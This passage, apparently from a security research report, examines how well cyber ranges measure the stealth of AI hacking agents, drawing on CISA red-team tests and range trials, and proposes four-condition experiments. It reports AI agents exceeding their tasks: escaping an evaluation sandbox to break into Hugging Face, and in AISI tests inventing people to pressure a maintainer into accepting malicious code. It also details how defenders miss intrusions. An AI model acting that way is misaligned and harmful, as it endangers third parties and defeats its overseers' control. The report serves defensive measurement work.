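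The two ranges had the same kinds of tools, the same attacker and the same defenders, so the difference in success rates, 100% on one and 0% on the other, must come mostly from the networks. These rates measure success rather than detection, but they are a reason not to treat any single range as representative of companies in general. Correcting both the cloud error and the background error on one range would still give a result for only that network.

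The military result may be weak evidence about detection. In earlier tests without a defender, an AI attacker needed about 48 cumulative hours to compromise the military range fully, and only 4 for the enterprise range. Attackers in the follow-up had about five and a half hours, which is enough for the enterprise range but far too little for the military one. Balassone and colleagues reply that longer sessions would have changed nothing, because the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans long before the end. Their definition of a compromise also requires only taking three hosts by moving through the network, which is much less demanding than full control. Both points have some force, but neither shows that detection kept the attackers out.

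Balassone and colleagues set out to measure stealth separately by recording how long the attacker worked before the defender responded and which action revealed it. This is more useful than a count of alerts because it shows whether the response came in time. On a quiet network, though, the time to detection will be too short because the defender has little to look at except the attacker.

In 8 of the 10 enterprise experiments, the attackers took over Velociraptor, the defender's management tool, and used it to control machines. Velociraptor was already installed, so this is living off the land, and the range's lack of background activity distorts the result more than its lack of a cloud connection does.

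#### Self-hosted tools and the cloud error

All three tools run on the range's own servers, so isolation weakens them less than it weakens a product like Defender, which relies on cloud services. For a company that uses the same tools, the missing cloud connection causes little error, and the range mainly understates how stealthy an AI attacker would be.

Many companies don't use open-source tools such as Wazuh and Velociraptor, however. Prinos and Brush report that six leading commercial vendors, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, hold 57.7% of the enterprise market. They object that the open-source tools follow rules that an operator sets, while the commercial products also determine on their own when to block an account or isolate a machine. The range lacks the vendor data and automatic response that a company with one of those products has, so it may well overstate an attacker's stealth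 against such a company.

Whether these trials overstate or understate stealth depends on which company the tester has in mind. An AI defender partly replaces the missing automatic response, but not the record of which files other customers have. The lack of that record matters only for attacks that bring in new files, and the attackers' use of Velociraptor suggests that some of the most successful attacks didn't need any.

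### Irregular's evasion scores

Irregular is the only tester here that publishes a separate score for evasion. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, but on short, self-contained tasks rather than attacks on a whole network.

GPT-6 Astra's success rate varied widely across the evasion challenges. According to Irregular, it solved 20 of the 22 short challenges at least once. It had a perfect average in the other two categories, network attack and vulnerability research, so the two challenges it never solved must have been about evasion. Its 52% average for evasion therefore combines two challenges it always failed with some it passed more than half the time. If a few of the evasion challenges depended on an offline product or an unusually quiet machine, a change in conditions could move the average a lot.

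The agent may also have failed some evasion tasks because it didn't achieve the goal, even though it avoided every alert. In that case, 52% understates its stealth. Irregular's assessment doesn't name the defensive tools, mention a cloud connection or describe any background activity, so readers can't estimate the size or even the direction of either error.

GPT-6 Astra and Sol did equally well at evasion, but Astra solved AISI's range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while Sol never solved it. Astra also averaged 59% on Irregular's longer attack scenarios, against 27% for Sol. Astra's success on AISI's range was therefore probably not due to better stealth, at least of the kind that Irregular measures. This is consistent with AISI's view that the result is about breaking in.

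### Which conditions the testers report

Prinos and Brush documented the state of the security product in detail in their experiments with NodeZero, which makes the experiments a useful contrast with the trials of AI agents.

| Trial | Defences | Access to a vendor's cloud | Background activity | What counted as a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Automated endpoint protection | Almost certainly none; no internet or cloud services | No real users | Control of the research domain |
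| AgentCyberRange | Antivirus, honeypots and a simulated defender on some ranges | Not stated; isolated networks | Not stated; 113 decoy hosts | Marker files on hosts |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | AI defenders with open-source tools | Not stated | None by definition before the defender joins | Flags or compromised hosts |
| Balassone and colleagues | AI defenders with Wazuh, Velociraptor and Elasticsearch | Not stated; tools run on the range | Not stated | Compromised hosts, and time to detection |
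| Irregular, evasion tasks | Not named | Not stated | Not stated | Average success rate |
| Prinos and Brush | Microsoft Defender XDR | Connected, but with cloud-delivered protection off | Windows' own processes | Events detected and prevented |

None of the six trials is known to have tested an attacker against the full product that a typical office would have. Even the one trial with a connected commercial product ran without cloud-delivered protection. None of the six reports how many false alarms the defenders handled at the same time.

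## Red teams and AI agents on live networks

None of those ranges had employees at work, and few had anyone who would respond to an alert. Attacks on real organisations are better evidence of how often defenders notice an intruder, and the most complete records are of attacks by humans. A red team attacks an organisation with its consent, imitating a real intruder, usually without warning the staff who watch for intrusions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs these tests on government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and has described three in detail. Because a red team knows what it did, CISA could compare the team's actions with what the defenders noticed.

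### How long CISA's teams went unnoticed

In 2022, a CISA red team attacked a large, fairly well-defended infrastructure operator over three months (CISA, 2023). The team found no easy way in through any of the operator's more than three million internet addresses, so it sent phishing emails. From the first infected workstations, it took control of the Windows domain and reached machines at several sites. As far as the team could tell, the operator's staff noticed none of this.

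A federal agency also failed to detect a red team in 2023. CISA's team took over the agency's Windows domain and a separate group of Solaris servers. After reaching its goals, the team switched to a wider mix of tools, including some typical of less skilled attackers, to test whether the defenders would react. After five months, it told the agency's security operations center about the intrusion. This duration and the earlier one are minimums, because in both cases the covert phase ended before the defenders had found the intruders.

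CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* covers a three-month test of a second infrastructure operator, whose defenders did fight back. But they started hunting only after CISA told them about the security hole its team had used to get in.

### Failures of detection and failures of triage

Some of the teams' activity left no usable record. The second operator had old machines without EDR, and the team stayed on them for months. The federal agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so evidence of the break-in could already have been lost by the fifth month.

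Other activity left records but apparently raised no alert. At the federal agency, a bug in one of the team's tools produced 8 GB of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's products did not classify it as unusual. At the second operator, where nobody monitored accounts for abnormal use, the team used stolen and forged logins throughout the Windows domain.

In several cases, though, staff didn't respond to what the security products detected. The agency's EDR detected and quarantined several of the team's tools, including the program delivered by phishing, but checking EDR alerts was not always part of the staff's daily routine. The second operator's EDR also stopped a phishing program, but nobody read the alert. The agency's system administrators also spent weeks investigating strange network behaviour without the SOC hearing about it.

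A grader on a range would have counted every one of those alerts as a detection. Background activity explains only part of the difference. CISA reports that the agency's administrators used so many different remote tools that analysts struggled to tell expected activity from anomalous activity. But the lack of a routine for reading alerts and the poor communication between teams would have caused trouble on a quiet network too. Simulated users can add noise to a range, but they can't reproduce an organization where nobody is responsible for reading the alerts.

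The agency also made little use of its antivirus software's reputation scores, which an isolated range would lack. It started using them to search for unusual programs only after the test, so the lack of reputation data in a range would have done little to weaken this agency's defense.

#### Blocks that don't end an attack

In CISA's tests, an automatic block usually didn't end the attack, although the threshold model treated it as the end. The tested agency's EDR quarantined several of the red team's tools, but the team carried on for months. The second operator's EDR blocked the team's attempt to get in by email, so it got in through a web server instead.

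This changes the result for new programs, the attack style for which isolation seemed to overstate stealth most. The model assumed that a connected product automatically blocks 80% of them. Suppose an agent tries a different program whenever one is blocked, each program has the same chance of being blocked, and nobody reads the alerts. The product then keeps out an agent with three programs 51% of the time (0.8³) and an agent with five 33% of the time. The isolated range in the model detects the first program 40% of the time, and its grader counts that as a detection. With five attempts, the range would therefore slightly understate the agent's stealth.

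Assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success favors the attacker, since a vendor that has seen four suspicious files from one machine may well distrust the fifth. A proper response to even one alert would also prevent later attempts. Still, a tester should record whether a block stopped the whole attack or only one program.

#### What a warning changed

At the second operator, the same defenders ignored a correct alert before somebody told them where to look and began hunting afterward. A week later they declared an incident. Over the following weeks they removed the red team from one machine after another until it had access to only four. The insiders supervising the test then asked the defenders to stand down so that the test could continue.

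Real analysts hired for a range always know to expect an attack, so their triage won't be realistic unless they also have other things to worry about.

The warning helped only where the operator had the means to detect the team's activity. On the Linux side, staff compared activity with an established baseline and noticed that somebody was using a powerful administrator's key at odd times and for unusual lengths of time. Defenders on a new range without a trained baseline might well have missed this use of living off the land. On the Windows side, the same staff missed most of what the team did, despite the same warning.

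To deal fully with the compromised Linux management server, defenders would have had to shut it down, causing downtime for hundreds of systems. Defenders on an empty range don't face that disruption.

### Actions meant to be noticed

At both infrastructure operators, CISA's teams finished by trying to get caught. Each team carried out 13 actions that should provoke a response. The table combines some of these actions.

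| Deliberate action | First operator, 2022 | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for open ports inside the network | No reaction | Scan not reported |
| Query all accounts and computers in the domain | Stopped; machine isolated and examined | Tool identified; one of the team's domains blocked for a time |
| Send 1 GB of mock sensitive data out | No reaction | First attempt probably blocked; second succeeded, and staff cut access hours later |
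| Plain web connection from a workstation to an outside machine | No reaction | Connection blocked; source machine apparently not identified |
| Lock several administrators' accounts | No reaction | Accounts reopened within minutes, probably automatically |
| Create a local administrator account | No reaction | Automatically stripped of its rights; no detection |
| Create a domain administrator account | No reaction | Alert was switched off; it worked when CISA repeated the test |
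| Move between machines with an administrator's account | No reaction | No reaction |
| Plain web connection from a domain controller to an outside machine | No reaction | No reaction |
| Run a well-known malicious file | Antivirus removed it | Endpoint protection removed it |
| Simulate ransomware | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it |

The first operator did not react to 10 of the 13 actions. CISA says in its summary that the operator detected nothing, even when the team tried to trigger a response, but its detailed list includes three reactions.

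Using the well-known malicious file was the only action that products stopped at both organisations. The products had a signature for it, as an offline product with recent updates would, so an isolated range would probably give the right result here. Neither operator reacted when the team used an administrator's account to move between machines. The model gave a similar result for living off the land, with detection rates of 10% in production and 50% on a range.

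The port scans fit the model less well. In the model, production networks catch 74% of fast scanning, but neither operator reported a scan. These scans covered only selected machines and may have been much smaller than the noisy sweeps that AI agents produce. Even so, the 74% now looks too high, because people may not notice a scan even when it stands out in the data.

"No reaction" can mean either that no alert appeared or that nobody acted on one, and CISA could not fully see how the second operator responded. The exception is the domain administrator account, for which an alert existed but was switched off. After staff switched it on, the same action on the same network triggered it. A range with every rule enabled would have scored this attack as detected.

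CISA's three tests are evidence that defenders of a production network can miss a great deal for months, including activity that their own tools have flagged. The tests don't give a general detection rate, because the targets are not a random sample of organisations. The red teams were also skilled and spent most of their time trying to stay hidden, whereas the agents in most range trials had no reason to.

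### AI agents with the defenders' consent

In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI let agents attack a staging version of its own research platform, a separate copy used for testing changes. The copy ran in a commercial cloud and had the same detection systems as the real platform, but no real data or production users. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

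The staff used models in three ways over two weeks. A coding agent read the source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher directed a model, approving each action. The autonomous agent and the researcher-directed model both found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data by combining five separate steps. One model found it for less than £150.

AISI had two detection systems running:

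- A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event.
- A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and has a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as anomalous. This included repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

Here the same actions triggered either no alerts or several, depending on the product. A stealth score for this agent would also depend on which actions the grader counted, and AISI doesn't report whether the advanced system flagged the five-step route or only the agent's clumsier attempts elsewhere.

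The missing cloud connection is unlikely to have distorted this test, since the target was itself a cloud system, but the missing users probably did. Traffic from a staging copy is unexpected partly because so little normally happens there, and the same traffic might have been less noticeable on the busy production platform. Repeated attempts to assume credentials are a more reliable signal, although faulty scripts cause them too. AISI doesn't say how quickly anyone would have acted on the alerts, so the test covers only alerting.

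A defender watching the network has little chance of seeing the source code analysis. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes this kind of work on a larger scale. Over a month, teams from nine UK government organisations used AI to search public code repositories and made 407 findings, some of them critical. They did not attack live services, so the exercise has no detection result. But an attacker could analyse a copy of public code in the same way and know where a flaw is before touching the network. An agent that has to discover the flaw by probing the network will make more noise than one that has already found it in the code. A range that withholds the code may therefore understate the agent's stealth.

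#### ARTEMIS on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a range trial on a production network. The researchers gave ten security professionals and several AI agents access to a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The network had real users, and the university required intrusion detection and EDR on its more sensitive systems.

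The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, directs smaller agents, up to eight at once in these tests. When a scan finds something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately sends one to investigate while the others continue. One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, with nine valid vulnerabilities in its first ten hours. It used models from 2025 that are now well behind the best.

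The score depended on the difficulty and seriousness of the vulnerabilities, not on stealth. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have stopped. A researcher watched each agent's work in real time, and an IT employee followed the network's logs. These were sensible precautions, because a careless scan can take down a service that people depend on.

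So some participants' actions set off the defences of a busy production network and would have led to a block. The researchers don't report how many such actions there were, or whether they came from the agents or the professionals. A count for the agents would have provided an alert rate in the presence of real background activity and, presumably, security products that could reach their vendors. It still would not have provided a response rate, because the staff knew that an attack was going on, as the second operator's staff did after CISA's warning.

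With normal defences, ARTEMIS would presumably have found fewer than nine vulnerabilities. It is unclear how many fewer, because an agent blocked on one route can move to another of the 8,000 machines.

### AI intrusions that nobody had agreed to

Defenders had no warning in three other cases. In two, AI agents went beyond the task a tester had given them. In the third, a hostile group used an AI agent deliberately.

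#### AISI's July 2026 tests

The test that led AISI to tighten its rules on internet access consisted of 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

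The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes. By then, the agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days. Few organisations have much legitimate Tor traffic, so monitoring for it should work almost as well on a busy network as on a quiet one.

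The people targeted responded well without any detection product. A maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who had become suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that several cases were close calls.

The alert led staff to only one run. They found all 10 runs that had misbehaved by searching and reading the transcripts of all 122, which recorded the agents' actions step by step. A company under attack has no such transcripts. With only its network monitoring, AISI might still believe that only one run had misbehaved.

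#### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented AI intrusion of 2026 also started in a test, when OpenAI was running hacking evaluations in an environment without direct internet access. Its agents found flaws in an internal server for software packages and used them to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find solutions to their tasks.

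OpenAI had several chances to notice before that. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through the package server and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep. The responders correctly traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the package server unavailable. The next day, investigators found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and closed the holes they knew about. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again a day later.

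The handling of the June alert was as clear a triage failure as any in CISA's tests. The tool correctly flagged the activity and responders traced it to its true source, but they judged it acceptable because hacking evaluations are supposed to involve hacking. At most companies, the innocent explanation for a suspicious alert is maintenance, but an AI laboratory's ordinary work can itself include port sweeps.

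Hugging Face, the victim, had no such explanation. The agents first ran their own commands on its production servers on Saturday 11 July, and in under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrative control across several clusters of machines. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion earlier that week. It probably found the agents about two days after their first commands, after most of the damage had been done.

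Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data. The system flagged the compromise by connecting several signals; no single alert exposed the agents. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers. If each had carried an independent chance of just 1 in 1,000 of prompting a response, half of all such intrusions would have ended within the first 700 actions. Either the chance was far smaller, or the actions were not independent and defenders tended to miss all of them for the same reason. The second explanation fits the threshold model's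 case in which an analyst makes one judgement about an account and applies it to everything that follows. An agent's large number of actions is thus weaker protection for the defender than it seems.

OpenAI realised what had happened later than Hugging Face did. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data were affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual identity-related requests from agents that were separately attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. On 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. They might have taken longer to make the connection if the agents had not also attacked OpenAI.

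#### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group's operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Some of the attacks succeeded, and Anthropic banned the group's accounts.

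Anthropic, which supplied the AI, discovered the campaign and could see all of it, whereas an individual bank would have seen at most an attack on itself.

| Case | Who noticed | Signal | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | AISI's security team | Data leaving through Tor | 28 July 2026, for activity from 25 July |
| Hugging Face intrusion, at the victim | Hugging Face | Several signals connected by AI-assisted triage | Probably about two days after the first commands |
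| Hugging Face intrusion, at the source | OpenAI | Unusual identity-related requests, then matching credentials | 19 to 20 July 2026, eight or nine days after the first commands |
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic | The AI provider's own monitoring for misuse | Mid-September 2025 |

Detection took days in these cases, whereas CISA's human teams went undetected for months. This difference doesn't show that AI agents are worse at hiding, because the agents in the first two cases were trying to finish a task quickly and had little reason to be quiet, and these cases are public only because somebody noticed them.

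The cases also provide almost no evidence about the error from missing cloud signals. The agents relied mainly on exposed credentials, faulty permissions and server flaws, which a vendor's record of rare files does not help detect. At Hugging Face, they ran a new control script on production servers, but the company attributes the detection to a combination of signals, not to a verdict on that file. The comparison of offline and online products remains better evidence for new programs on office computers, where isolation should matter most.

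### Intrusions missing from the record

Public cases include only intrusions that somebody eventually noticed, so a detection rate calculated from them would be 100%, whatever the true rate. This selection also distorts any comparison of attack styles based on those cases.

Suppose AI agents carry out 100 intrusions, half of them noisy and half quiet. If defenders notice 80% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones, the public record will contain 40 noisy intrusions and 5 quiet ones. Someone reading it would think that about nine in ten AI intrusions are noisy, when the true share is half.

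The same problem affects data on detection delays. AI agents have been capable of whole intrusions for only a short time, so the known delays are bound to be short. An intrusion that takes two years to discover won't appear in the record until long after the models behind it are obsolete.

CISA's results avoid this selection effect within each test because the red team knows which of its actions nobody noticed. AISI's transcripts also avoid it. ARTEMIS's results could have too, if the researchers had published the number of flagged actions.

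AI providers see some of what victims miss, as in the espionage campaign, but they can't see an attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on private hardware. Hugging Face used such a model for its own investigation because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, and an attacker could choose one for similar reasons. Monitoring can also be weaker for a provider's internal use than for its customers' use. OpenAI states that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but those safeguards were not in place for the internal evaluations.

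Ranges also do not measure whether the AI provider detects an attack. An agent could evade a bank's defences completely and still lose its account because the provider noticed the misuse. The attack would count as stealthy on a range, which is correct if the question is whether the bank could protect itself.

Of the organisations involved in these cases, AISI is best placed to estimate how much goes unnoticed. It is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour missed at the time, and it could publish the result as a rate because it knows how many runs it has done.

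## Test designs that could separate the two errors

A production network differs from an isolated range in both its cloud connection and its users, so comparing the two environments gives only the net error. To measure each error separately, a tester has to change one condition at a time on the same range.

### The four-condition experiment

The tester gives the same agent the same task with cloud-delivered detection on or off, and with background activity present or absent. That makes four conditions. The same analysts watch all four, and some sessions contain no attack, so that an alert doesn't automatically mean the agent. A run counts as detected if the product or an analyst acts in time to stop the attack. These rates are invented:

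| | Quiet network | Busy network |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud detection off | 50% | 20% |
| Cloud detection on | 75% | 60% |

The ordinary isolated range, which is quiet and has the cloud off, detects 50% of attacks. The busy network with the cloud on, which is closest to production, detects 60%. The range therefore overstates the agent's stealth by 10 percentage points.

A tester who skipped the busy network with the cloud on would get this wrong. Starting from the isolated range, turning on the cloud adds 25 points and adding users removes 30. Together these suggest a production rate of 45%, and so a range that slightly understates stealth. The missing 15 points are the interaction, the amount by which the cloud's effect changes when the network is busy:

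(60 − 20) − (75 − 50) = 15

The threshold model produces these rates if local detection catches half of attacks, busy analysts act on 40% of the resulting alerts, and the cloud automatically blocks half of all attacks. Analysts would have stopped half of the blocked attacks anyway on the quiet network, but only a fifth on the busy one.

If the cloud only raised alerts for the same analysts to read, they would ignore most of those too. The detection rate on the busy network with the cloud on would then be 30%, and the interaction would be −15. The sign of the interaction therefore suggests whether the cloud helps mainly by blocking or by alerting.

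#### How many runs it takes

Each condition needs roughly 16p(1 − p)/d² runs for an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, where p is the average detection rate and d is the difference between the two rates. For rates of 50% and 70%, that is 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.04, or about 96 runs per condition.

| 20-point difference to be found | Runs per condition | Runs in all four |
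|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the cloud, or of background activity | 48 | 192 |
| Difference between two particular conditions | 96 | 384 |
| Interaction | 192 | 768 |

Detecting the average effect takes fewer runs because all four conditions contribute to it. Smaller differences require many more runs. Detecting the 10-point net error in the example would take nearly 400 runs in each of the two conditions compared.

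GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so 384 runs of that length would occupy one copy of the range for about eight months. Using several copies would shorten this, but analysts would still have to watch them.

Users also change the attack, because they leave passwords on machines and open emails. An agent might get further on the busy network, which would give the defenders more chances to catch it. Testers should therefore record how far each run got, or replay one fixed sequence of actions in all four conditions as a check.

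### What existing laboratories can contribute

Prinos and Brush have built much of what these tests need. Their practice network has seven Windows machines and one Linux machine, split between two separately administered groups. A control program checks that the machines and their security software work, launches NodeZero, collects the records, and then resets the machines and clears old alerts. It matches NodeZero's log of its own actions with Defender's records and each machine's event logs. In nine days, the researchers ran 20 attacks and collected about 2,400 attacker actions and 207,000 Defender alerts.

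The experiment compared two language models that chose Defender's security policies, so it did not vary cloud conditions or background activity. Its network had no users and cloud-delivered protection was off, but it still doesn't quite match the quiet condition with the cloud off, because Defender's automated response made up about 99% of the recorded blocks after the baseline runs. A fully isolated range would probably have lost that response. "Cloud off" can therefore mean disabling one setting or disconnecting the network entirely, and the two may give very different detection rates.

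The trial also exposed several traps for a larger experiment:

- **Drift.** Because Defender's automated restrictions varied so much between baseline runs, testers should mix the four conditions in random order. Otherwise they may mistake a change in the product for an effect of the cloud.
- **The starting account.** After the baseline runs, Defender restricted essentially one account, the one NodeZero used for its first foothold. Repeating every run from one account could make the result depend on that choice.
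- **Timing.** Neither of the two main policy rules logged a block within a minute of a matching attack step. Typical gaps were 8 to 24 minutes. Given Defender's hourly limit on recording these events, its log alone can't show whether such a block came in time.

#### Connecting a range through a narrow opening

Palmer and Chen's *Automating GOAD and Live Malware Labs* describes a similar practice network monitored by the security company Elastic's products. The network includes a working backdoor, so it needs isolation, but its telemetry has to reach Elastic's cloud for analysis. Palmer and Chen block outbound traffic except to two Elastic addresses, one for managing the sensors and one for receiving data, and to name-lookup servers where necessary.

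This turns on only part of the cloud. According to Elastic's configuration guide, each machine queries the company's reputation service at a separate address, which Palmer and Chen don't allow. Elastic's cloud can therefore analyse what happens on the range, but the machines can't check a file's reputation. Palmer and Chen also set the product to detect without blocking, so their laboratory can't measure automatic blocks.

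Elastic's software makes a cleaner comparison possible. Its documentation describes a setting that lets administrators permit five cloud services individually. A tester could permit only protection updates in the cloud "off" condition, to keep the product up to date, and add the reputation and malware lookups in the "on" condition. The malware lookup checks for known false positives before the software raises an alert, so it can reduce the number of alerts. Testers should therefore count false alerts in every condition.

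Sample submission is on by default but should be turned off in both the connected and disconnected runs. Otherwise the vendor could study the agent's tools from the connected runs and send what it learns to the disconnected machines in an update. With Defender, however, turning it off also disables the "block at first sight" feature, so the test would underestimate what the cloud adds.

Every permitted address also weakens containment, as OpenAI's package server did before the Hugging Face intrusion. A tester running a highly capable agent may reasonably skip the connected conditions because of this risk, or run them with a fixed attack script instead of the agent.

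### Simulated users

Few testers could pay a hundred people to do office work on a range for months, so the busy conditions need simulated users. After the DARPA evaluations, MIT Lincoln Laboratory built LARIAT, whose virtual users operate real browsers and office programs. LARIAT uses Markov models, in which the probability of each possible next action depends on the current one, so the users behave differently from one another without acting completely at random.

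The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University later developed GHOSTS. *GHOSTS in the Machine* (Updyke, Dobson and colleagues, 2018) describes how its characters browse the web, email each other, run commands, edit documents and sometimes do nothing. GHOSTS controls the machine's actual browser instead of generating web requests directly, so an EDR should record much the same program launches as it would with a person at the keyboard. It is still in use. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) describes an industrial test network with five scripted roles, including an engineer and two users who fall victim to the attack.

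The evidence that GHOSTS is realistic is thin. Participants in three military exercises rated the realism highly, but only 22 of 62 returned the survey. Organisers also had to reduce the characters' activity after the first week, partly because of participants' feedback. Trainees' impressions can't establish whether the characters set off as many false alerts as real employees would.

Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) ran a more objective test in *PHASE*. They trained a classifier on a university's connection logs to distinguish people's computers from devices such as printers, thermostats and servers, and it was over 90% accurate. Then they ran a widely used user simulator, the Human plugin for MITRE's Caldera, on 14 Linux virtual machines. The simulator averaged 0.24 to 0.31, depending on the version of the classifier, on a scale where anything above 0.5 counts as human. Adding one-hour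 breaks raised the scores.

The score may be low partly because the simulator ran on virtual servers and the classifier had learned to treat servers as non-human. The improvement also came from tuning the simulator to this classifier, so another detector might still recognise it easily. But the result suggests that simulated users can leave regularities of their own, which a detector may learn instead of normal human behaviour.

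Language models could make the activity more varied. In *Chimera* (2025), they play employees such as developers, analysts and administrators. A simulated administrator who really has to repair a server might produce the confusing but legitimate work that scripts lack. These employees may also fall for phishing, so *Chimera* restricts what each can access. They probably would not fall for it as often as people do. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tested how well twelve models imitate people's security attitudes and behaviour, and their average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100.

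*LEGION* (2026) takes a more direct approach by generating harmless events that resemble signs of an attack. This is the right kind of noise, but the builder chooses the amount. If a tester doubles the noise and detection falls, the measured background error has grown because of the tester's choice.

The most important check is to run the same product on the range and at a real company, then compare the number of false alerts per user per day for each rule. If the range produces a tenth as many, its "busy" condition is still much quieter than the company's network. McHugh could not find a check of this kind for the DARPA simulation.

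### Two partial remedies

#### Mixing range records into real logs

Testers can get real background activity without running an agent on a production network. They record an agent's attack on a range, change the machine names, accounts and times to fit a company, and insert the records into a copy of the company's logs. The company's detection rules process the mixture, and its analysts receive the alerts in their usual queue without knowing which ones come from the inserted records. This design adds human analysts to Mahoney and Chan's mixing experiment.

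The share that analysts act on in time estimates q, the threshold model's most important unknown. About 100 independent judgements would estimate q to within 10 percentage points. Many analysts can judge the same recorded attack, so this takes far less work than 100 new runs, although several judgements of one attack provide little information about other attacks.

Unusual software versions or naming may reveal that the inserted records came from the range. Testers should therefore insert records of harmless range activity too, so that coming from the range is not itself a sign of an attack. Someone also has to intercept the analysts' responses before one of them disconnects a real server.

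Mixing does not correct the cloud error, because the original attack ran without cloud signals. A recorded agent also cannot react to defenders. If an analyst locks an account, the recorded agent carries on as before, whereas a live one might stop or find another way in.

Real logs also contain private data. Lamp and colleagues needed approval from an ethics board just to use connection logs. They stripped out personal information, anonymised the addresses, and never moved the data off the storage cluster. Analysts need to see who ran which command, so they can't triage properly with that much removed. The company's own staff would probably have to do the triage on its own systems and give outsiders only the totals.

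#### Checking files after the run

A tester can also save the agent's files and look them up later. Microsoft's FileProfile function takes a file's hash and returns its worldwide prevalence, the date Microsoft first saw it, its signer and the name of any known threat. The tester could then see if the agent had used a well-known hacking tool, which a connected product would probably have recognised.

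The lookup will usually find nothing for a program the agent has just written. This confirms the file is new but doesn't show whether a connected product would have blocked it. To find out, the tester has to put the file on a disposable connected machine and let the product scan and run it. Repeating this with the files that local detection missed would estimate c for AI-written tools, which antivirus tests on month-old malware can't do.

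Unlike a hash lookup, a scan may send the file to the vendor, which would teach the vendor to recognise the tool. Testers should therefore finish every run before scanning any files, then do the scans soon afterwards. They also need to deliver each file as the imagined attacker would.

### What a range report should state

Most testers won't run hundreds of attacks in four conditions, but they can describe the one condition they used. Naming the security product is not enough, because its settings affect what it detects. Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026* describes a UK military exercise with over 2,500 participants whose defenders used Elastic's endpoint product. For most of the exercise, the organisers turned off the product's blocking and its detection of threats in memory, because memory detection finds most of the attackers' implants. This gave the defenders attacks to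 practise on, but a detection rate measured with those features off would badly overstate the attackers' stealth against the full product.

The minimum is four items, here with entries for an invented trial:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud connection | Product, version and disabled protections; which cloud services the defended machines could reach; date of the last update | Product X 9.2, blocking on; updates allowed, reputation lookups and sample collection off; updated on the day of each run |
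| Background activity | Number and type of users; false alerts per day without an attack | 40 scripted office users, no administrators; 3 false alerts a day |
| Baseline period | How long detectors learned before the attack, on what activity, and what the tester reset between runs | 14 days with the same 40 users; saved baseline restored and old alerts cleared before each run |
| Scoring rule | What counted as a detection, who judged it and by when; number of runs | An analyst isolated the right machine before the agent reached its goal; 11 of 30 runs |

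The scoring entry should also give the number of runs that raised an alert, whether or not anyone acted on it. If 24 of the 30 runs raised one, a reader can tell that the agent was fairly easy to detect and that the analysts let 13 of those attacks through.
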